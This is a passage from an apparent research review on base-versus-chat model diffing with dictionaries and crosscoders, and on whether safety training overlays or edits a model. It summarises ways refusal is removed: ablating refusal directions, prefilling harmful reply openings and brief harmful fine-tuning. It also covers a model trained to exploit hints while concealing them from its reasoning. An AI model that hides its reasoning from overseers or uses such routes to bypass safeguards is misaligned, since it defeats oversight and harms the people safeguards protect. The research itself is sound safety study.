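The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a score for every feature from the activation $x$, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to 0. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ sums the vectors of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. The two $b$ terms are constants. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat x$.

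Suppose a dictionary has three features with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same vectors. For the activation (3, 4.5), the scores are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. If $k$ is 1, only the third feature remains, and the reconstruction is (3.24, 4.32), which misses 0.3% of the activation's squared length. Real dictionaries are much larger. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as Python code, and researchers work out its meaning by reading the passages that activate it most.

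### Using a base model's dictionary on a chat model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, found that a dictionary trained on a base model usually reconstructs the chat model's activations well. We would expect poor reconstructions if post-training had created many new concepts. When the researchers replaced the middle-layer activations of Mistral-7B's chat version with reconstructions from the base model's dictionary, the chat model predicted text almost as well as with a dictionary trained on its own activations. The result was similar for a small Qwen model, but not for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, whose weights had changed unusually much in post-training. The dictionaries also failed on the less than 1% of activations with extremely large norms, mostly at the marker that begins a text.

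Good average reconstruction is weak evidence against new features, because a new feature active on one token in a thousand would hardly affect the average. Transfer would also be trivial if the two models' activations were nearly identical.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested that last possibility. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features, with 100 active per token, on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Switching from ordinary text to chat text increased the dictionaries' unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat models' activations added another 2% to 3%, so most of the increase came from the change in text rather than from post-training.

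Galichin and colleagues then selected the tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. At these tokens, 10% to 50% of the features active in at least one model were active in both. If each model had 100 active features, 18 to 67 of them would be shared. The reconstruction error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two activations. They conclude that post-training changes which existing features are active, and call this feature drift.

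The error ratio is weaker evidence against new features than it looks. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared difference of 0.2 times their squared length. A dictionary that missed 14% of the squared length would therefore have an error ratio of 0.7 or lower on every selected token, and the missing part could still contain a new feature. The low overlap also needs a control, since random noise of the same size might change which features are active.

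### Old features that control refusal

The more direct evidence comes from refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Galichin and colleagues measured how much more active each base-dictionary feature was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. They took the 64 features with the largest difference in each and combined their vectors, with no negative weights, to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. Then they removed the combined direction from the chat model's activations on 100 harmful prompts, or added it on 100 harmless ones:

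| Features selected in | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful prompts after removal | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |

Without any change, the chat model responded safely to all the harmful prompts. Removing the combination of features selected in the chat model was about as effective as removing the true refusal direction, so vectors that the dictionary learned from the base model alone are enough to control refusal in the chat model. Only 5 of these 64 features were also among those that best separate harmful prompts in the base model.

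A cosine of 0.51 is well above chance, since 64 random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach about 0.17 at best. But it leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. The rest may be noise or prompt topics, which a difference in means also picks up, or it may contain something the base model never had.

The two lists might also differ partly because of the prompts. The chat model's prompts used its chat template and the base model's used a plain format, so the features came from different tokens. The paper doesn't describe what the 64 features respond to in the base model, so it can't show that post-training gave a known concept a new trigger.

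### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from both models at once. It reads the base and chat activations for the same token and gives each feature $j$ one strength, $f_j$, but two vectors:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base vector should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

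$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

Equal lengths give 0.5, and a base vector of length 0 gives 1. Features above 0.9 count as chat-only.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and the researchers couldn't readily interpret most of these. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned vectors in the two models, but a few thousand had vectors that were unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the chat model was using an old concept in a new way. A follow-up, *Insights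 on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), reported that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things.

### Shared features counted as new

Many of these features may not be exclusive. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the L1 penalty that the original crosscoder uses, instead of TopK, to keep the number of active features low. The penalty adds to the loss each feature's strength times the summed lengths of its two vectors.

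The penalty can erase a weak but real vector. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and its true vector has length 2 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.8 times the length, the best length is 0.4 below the true one, or 0 if that would be negative. The crosscoder therefore learns a length of 1.6 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the feature is classed as chat-only.

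The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting one shared feature into two. For a shared feature with two vectors of length 1, the penalty is the feature's strength times 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together reconstruct the same activations and add up to the same penalty. Limiting the number of active features would favor the shared feature, because it counts as one active feature instead of two. Minder and colleagues therefore trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text.

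To check the chat-only features, they took each one's chat vector and found the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fitted the activations of each model. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is close to 0 if the feature is absent from the base model and close to 1 if it is equally present in both. If the concept appears with equal strength in both models, but in the base model on only half the tokens where the feature is active, $\nu$ is 0.5. Features with a ratio above 0.6 counted as false:

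| Models compared | Counted as new, L1 | Of these, false | Counted as new, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

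In the L1 crosscoders, between 49.5% and 98.3% of the features that appeared new were not actually new. The corrected count for Gemma, from a BatchTopK crosscoder, is 134 of 73,728 features (0.2%) when judged by vector length, but the count depends on the criterion. By the scaling ratio, 301 features in the same crosscoder score below 0.2 and 979 score below 0.4.

BatchTopK also favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried a version without this preference. It produced more chat-only features, but splitting affected them more, and the number of genuinely chat-only features didn't rise.

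### What remained after the correction

The remaining features in Gemma were much easier to interpret. Some were active on requests for harmful instructions, on stereotypes, or when the user stated something false. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and only weakly to "When are people scared?". Adding the harmful-request feature to a question about making cheese made the chat model say it couldn't provide instructions. Adding the stereotype feature at five times the strength produced a warning about stereotypes instead. In both cases, the model still went on to discuss cheese-making.

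To measure how much of the chat model's behaviour these features explain, the team added them to the base model's activations at layer 13 and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They ranked 3,176 features by how chat-specific their vector lengths were. Adding the top half removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's normal output over nine tokens near the start of the response, while adding the bottom half removed 6%. Using every feature in the dictionary removed 78% over those tokens but only 59% over whole responses, where the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference. The dictionary may therefore miss many changes, including new features.

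About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the formatting tokens of the chat template. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone did as well as adding the top half of the features. This makes it harder to tell whether a chat-only feature represents a new concept. A base model is unlikely to gather information about a request at a formatting token, so an old concept that post-training copies there would look like a chat-only feature.

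### A model trained to hide its use of hints

Singhal and Kumar (2026) show how hard it can be to find a particular change in *Believe It or Not* (a different paper from the implanted-facts study with the same main title described earlier). They used GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing reasoning that never mentioned them. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without.

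They then examined the new model with cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries that read the residual stream at one layer and predict what the MLPs add at that layer and later ones. The transcoders had been trained on the original model, so Singhal and Kumar took poor reconstruction of the new model as a sign of new computation, and found it concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features were active on every tested prompt in the new model and on none in the original.

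These features probably represent something the original model already computed on other text, because they belong to a dictionary learned from that model. The original had already been post-trained, so the comparison is about further training. Most importantly, the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change from GRPO, and the method couldn't distinguish the use of hints from harmless formatting changes.

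The same problem weakens another of the paper's conclusions. The changes in reconstruction correlated at 0.971 between prompts with correct hints and prompts with wrong ones. Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content, but a large change in format, common to both kinds of prompt, would produce the same correlation. A copy of the model trained with GRPO on the same questions without hints would be a better baseline.

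### What each method would miss

The base-dictionary experiments and the crosscoder experiments can describe the same change in opposite ways, because a search limited to old features can't identify a new one. Suppose the base model has a feature for danger at (1, 0) and one for requests for instructions at (0, 1), and post-training creates a feature for dangerous requests at (0.6, 0.8). The base dictionary can reconstruct the new feature perfectly as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, so the change would look like two old features becoming active together. If the new feature pointed along a dimension that the old ones didn't cover, it would end up in the reconstruction error.

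The crosscoder can make the opposite error and count a reused feature as new. If post-training gives an old feature a new trigger, the chat model will use its vector on tokens where the base model doesn't. The scaling test considers only tokens on which the crosscoder's feature is active, so it can miss the base model's use of the same concept elsewhere. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish new features from repurposed ones. Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, as would be expected if post-training had repurposed an old feature.

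Lindsey and colleagues expected crosscoders to be the better choice when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation. Researchers could test the two accounts directly on refusal in Gemma 2 2B, which both approaches have studied at neighbouring depths. They could search a large, varied collection of text for places where the base model's activations point strongly along the chat-only refusal vectors. If those places had a recognisable theme, such as warnings or crime reports, the base model would already have the concept, and post-training would have changed only what triggers it. Researchers could also train a second dictionary on what the base dictionary fails to reconstruct in the chat model. If the second dictionary had a feature that was active on harmful requests and controlled refusal, that would be good evidence that post-training had added something.

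## Whether safety training edits the model or overlays it

Results like these bear on a broader claim, that safety training leaves the pretrained model much as it was and adds a thin layer of control. The argument for calling safety training an overlay has four steps:

1. The model's knowledge and its representation of truth survive post-training.
2. Refusal depends on a small mechanism.
3. A little further training can undo refusal.
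4. A change that is small, easy to reverse and leaves the rest of the model intact is an overlay.

If this is right, a model that refuses a dangerous request still has the ability to fulfil it, and only a small control stops it.

### Which knowledge survives

The best evidence that knowledge survives post-training is Du and colleagues' finding that the base model's activations for facts, and its truth direction, still worked in the post-trained model. But they tested facts such as the location of Paris, which safety training would not be expected to change. Knowledge that a model refuses to share is a better test. Chat models gave unsafe answers after researchers removed their refusal direction, so safety training had not erased all the knowledge behind those answers.

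Post-training can also preserve knowledge while changing how the model uses it. In the experiments on who had written a text, Laubrock found that the representation of the text survived post-training, but that in some models less of this information reached the position where the model answers. The change involved weights in early layers and affected how the model related the question to the text. Laubrock therefore accepts the superficial alignment hypothesis for the representation of the text, but not for the model as a whole.

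### Safety in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. The base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", these shares fell to 2% and 1%. Base models can already continue a refusal, so training only has to make them begin one.

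To see whether chat models had learned this shortcut, the team compared each one with its base model at every token of a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities as

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ comes from the chat model and $q$ from the base model. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the base model does the reverse, the divergence is 1.76. If at a later token the chat model splits its probability 50–50 between two words and the base model splits it 60–40, the divergence is 0.02. In both model families, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

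This pattern can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and, once it has begun, completes it with probability 0.9, so it gives a complete harmful answer with probability 0.63. If training lowers the first number to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged, that probability falls to 0.009, but the model still completes 90% of the harmful answers it begins. The Llama chat model behaved somewhat like this. It gave no harmful answers under normal conditions, but when a reply already contained the first 5 to 40 tokens of one, it produced harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases. This is some of the best evidence for an overlay, because the model still has its old ability to produce harmful content once the reply is past its opening.

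Qi and colleagues think the training data explain the pattern, because people don't write examples in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful start, so it is rarely penalised for what follows one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically. If the base model tends to continue a text in the way it began, SFT and DPO provide only a weak training signal at later positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive gradients from more parts of the loss.

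Safety training doesn't have to concentrate its changes in the first tokens of a response, though common methods do. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model further on examples that switch from a harmful start to a refusal. Harmful continuations fell to 3–5%, with only a small loss of general usefulness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of training suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before it commits to a decision, and most of the difference from the unaligned model falls within that assessment.

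A token's position also doesn't show how much of the network is involved in choosing it. A model may use every layer to choose between "I" and "Sure" as its first word. Output probabilities don't reveal everything the model represents later in the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of replies. Probes at these tokens separated harmful replies from harmless ones increasingly well as the replies got longer. The model still represented harm long after the opening, even where this didn't stop it from continuing.

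### The size of the weight change

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on the wrapper experiments, looked for the safety mechanism in the weights. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with a subject, because neither alone makes a request unsafe. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. They then trained the models with SFT, DPO or unlearning to answer every unsafe input with the same "null" token.

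Subtracting an MLP's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards gives the change, $\Delta W$. It had a clear effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. Its output also pointed mostly in directions that the original weights could not produce. This invented example has both properties:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

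Let the first coordinate of an input represent its topic and the second how unsafe it is. A safe input (3, 0) gives the output (3, 0) before and after training. For an unsafe input (3, 1), training changes the output from (3, 0) to (3, 2). The original 3 remains, and later layers can use the new 2 as a signal to refuse. A jailbreak that disguises the same request as (3, 0.1) produces a signal of only 0.2. In the study, successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe inputs.

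Adding a larger multiple of $\Delta W$ to the SFT model made it more robust to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs, as expected if the change acts as a separate control. But the artificial task makes this result more likely, because the model learns a single reply to every unsafe input. This is an extreme version of the shared refusal openings that Labunets studied, and it should produce a concentrated mechanism. After training, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe activations, compared with 12% among safe ones. Safe and unsafe activations separated similarly in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but those comparisons were between base and chat models, which differ by all of post-training and not just its safety component.

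Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis don't agree on what makes a change small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that some cite how little data an adaptation needs, others how few parameters it changes, and others how much a prompt can achieve without training.

Experiments that disable part of a network have a related problem, because they can show that a behavior depends on that part but not that the part is the whole mechanism. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites studies that trace safety to 50 attention heads, to 5% of neurons and even to a single neuron, which can't all be complete accounts. A refusal may depend on a single direction at one layer and still involve computations throughout the network.

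### How easily training undoes refusal

Fine-tuning can quickly remove refusal. Six steps of training on harmful answers raised the share of harmful requests that the Llama-2 chat model answered from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues found that the model's predictions for the first few tokens of its response changed most. When they limited how much fine-tuning could change the predictions for the first five tokens, the final rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%.

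Training on harmless data can also weaken refusal, though not in every model. Training on dialogue summarisation raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4% in the Llama chat model, but only from 1.8% to 2.0% in the Gemma chat model.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a general explanation, which they call elasticity: when further training disturbs a post-trained model, it tends to return to its pretrained behaviour. They treat the model as a program that compresses its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data and $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data. When a little new data is added, the theorem states that

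$$\text{loss of fit to } D_2 \;\sim\; \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \times \text{loss of fit to } D_1$$

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. But the theorem describes a model trained on all the data together. Developers train on the datasets in sequence, so the most recent data may have far more influence than their volume suggests.

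The experiments offer some support. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap in one was tiny (0.1719 versus 0.1721). The loss also depends on how predictable each checkpoint's text is, so it is an imperfect measure of how hard the model was to change.

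In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started safer, but lost safety faster and ended up less safe. Safety also dropped more steeply at first in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. Learning to imitate unsafe answers would lower safety even without a pull towards pretraining, and larger models may learn faster. Neither readily explains why the models with more safe training ended up less safe.

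A model can return to its old behaviour and still differ from the original model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on positive film reviews, then reversed the effect until their behaviour scores returned to the starting level. The models still gave the reviews a higher probability than the base model did. After the longest initial training, the average log-probability per token was −2.874, compared with −3.000 in the base model, which makes each token about 13% more probable on average. Models with more initial training also relearned the behaviour faster. If fast relearning shows that an old ability survived, this result suggests that some effects of the new training also survived its reversal.

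How fast a model reverts also depends on the kind of new data, not just the amount. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that examples far from the model's current predictions caused the most reversion.

The strongest evidence against the argument from reversibility comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). It changed the pretraining data so that some models were less misaligned from the start, then fine-tuned all four of its main models on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. Every model became misaligned, and no kind of pretraining gave consistent protection. Tendencies formed in pretraining can't be an overlay added afterwards, yet they were also easy to reverse, so fast reversal shows that a behaviour is fragile but doesn't show that it is an overlay.

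### A small edit to a stored fact

Even if refusal were small, reversible and separate from the model's knowledge, it might not be an overlay. Stored facts are a useful test case. As Du and colleagues note, Meng and colleagues (2022) edited individual facts with targeted changes to the weights. A two-dimensional memory shows how such an edit can work. Suppose the vector (1, 0) stands for the Eiffel Tower as an input and Paris as an output, and (0, 1) stands for the Colosseum as an input and Rome as an output. The original weights and the edit are

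$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

After the edit, the memory places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and leaves the Colosseum's location unchanged. Subtracting $\Delta W$ restores the original answer. The edit is small, reversible and limited to one fact, so it meets every condition that the argument's last step sets for an overlay. Yet it has overwritten a fact, because the memory no longer produces Paris for the Eiffel Tower. The original fact was also not a mere overlay on the model just because such a small edit could replace it.

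In the safety example above, by contrast, the old output was still present and training had added a second signal next to it. The argument's last step therefore omits the defining condition of an overlay, which is that the old computation still runs behind the new control. Reversibility can't replace this condition, because anyone with the old weights can reverse any change.

Some evidence meets this condition. The Llama chat model can still continue harmful answers, and whether it does depends largely on how the reply begins. The decision to refuse differs because base models already refuse some harmful requests. Post-training may have strengthened or rewired that tendency instead of adding a control to a model that had none.

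### The case for editing

Safety training could edit a model even if nearly all of the model's factual knowledge survives. A model also consists of how it interprets requests, chooses between responses and expresses confidence. If safety training changes these, it edits the model, just as changing its factual knowledge would.

Much of the evidence comes from refusal. The base model's refusal direction barely works in the instruct version of Llama, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found a different direction after each of three training methods. In Gemma 2 2B, post-training seems to have repurposed existing features for refusal. Some models trained for redundancy still refused after researchers removed ten refusal directions, so their refusals did not depend on a small, removable component. Further safety training also made Llama refuse more factual questions, which a control limited to harmful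 requests should not have affected.

Many of the broader changes may not come from safety training, which weakens this case. For example, post-trained models are wrong more often than base models when they are confident, but developers train them for helpfulness, style and reasoning at the same time. Some of the evidence that training rewires refusal also depends on comparing directions from different prompts and token positions.

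The evidence best supports a mixed account of ordinary safety training. Facts and the ability to produce harmful text mostly stay in place, as the overlay view predicts, but training changes how the model gets from recognising a request to responding to it. That change often looks more like repurposing, and its form depends on the training recipe.

### Knowledge the model never learned

Developers can also remove dangerous material before pretraining, so that later controls have less dangerous knowledge to restrict. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might concern dual-use biology, which can be used for good or harm. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version also used a classifier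 in the last part of training to keep flagged documents it judged harmless.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous material. They used multiple-choice questions to test related but relatively harmless knowledge. Because the longest answer was correct 46% of the time, they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scored each answer separately. Both methods suppressed the knowledge about equally well, with little effect on general abilities.

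The difference appeared with further training. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, even when the new text was ordinary encyclopedia articles, but the same articles didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on text about the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood. We would expect this if circuit-broken models have to regain access to knowledge while filtered models have to learn it for the first time, as in the experiments with Korean. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms.

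Filtering removed facts from the models, but when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, they still answered about as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to answer from such a passage, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood every attack.

The contrast may not extend to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering toxic text from pretraining has not produced protection as durable. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can be willing to help with a dangerous task without knowing how. There is therefore no obvious way to create a model that never learned to comply. Such a model would be the ideal control for testing whether refusal training overlays compliance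 or replaces it. The filtered models also had no formal instruction tuning, so the study didn't test how filtering and ordinary refusal training interact.

### Larger and proprietary models

The experiments on removing refusal directions included models with up to 72 billion parameters, and those on truth directions included models with up to 70 billion, but few studies compared models that large with their base versions. Ji and colleagues found that reversion became stronger as model size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a range too narrow to predict what happens in much larger models. Qi and colleagues chose Llama-2 and Gemma because they considered their safety training closest to that of leading proprietary models, a reasonable judgement that they couldn't check against those models' weights.

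Some developers have compared their own base and post-trained models. OpenAI showed that GPT-4's calibration got worse during post-training, and Anthropic found, using a crosscoder, that Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model shared nearly all the features in the crosscoder's dictionary. These results suggest that some patterns from small models also occur in large ones. But calibration is weak evidence about refusal, and the original crosscoder method is prone to misclassifying features. Neither comparison tested whether the base model's refusal mechanism still works in the finished model.

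When a proprietary model fails to give dangerous information, outsiders often can't tell whether it is withholding the information or never learned it, because its pretraining data may have been filtered. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content by 2025, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. A developer could test the overlay account by applying its base model's refusal and truth directions to the finished model, and could publish the scores without releasing either set of weights.
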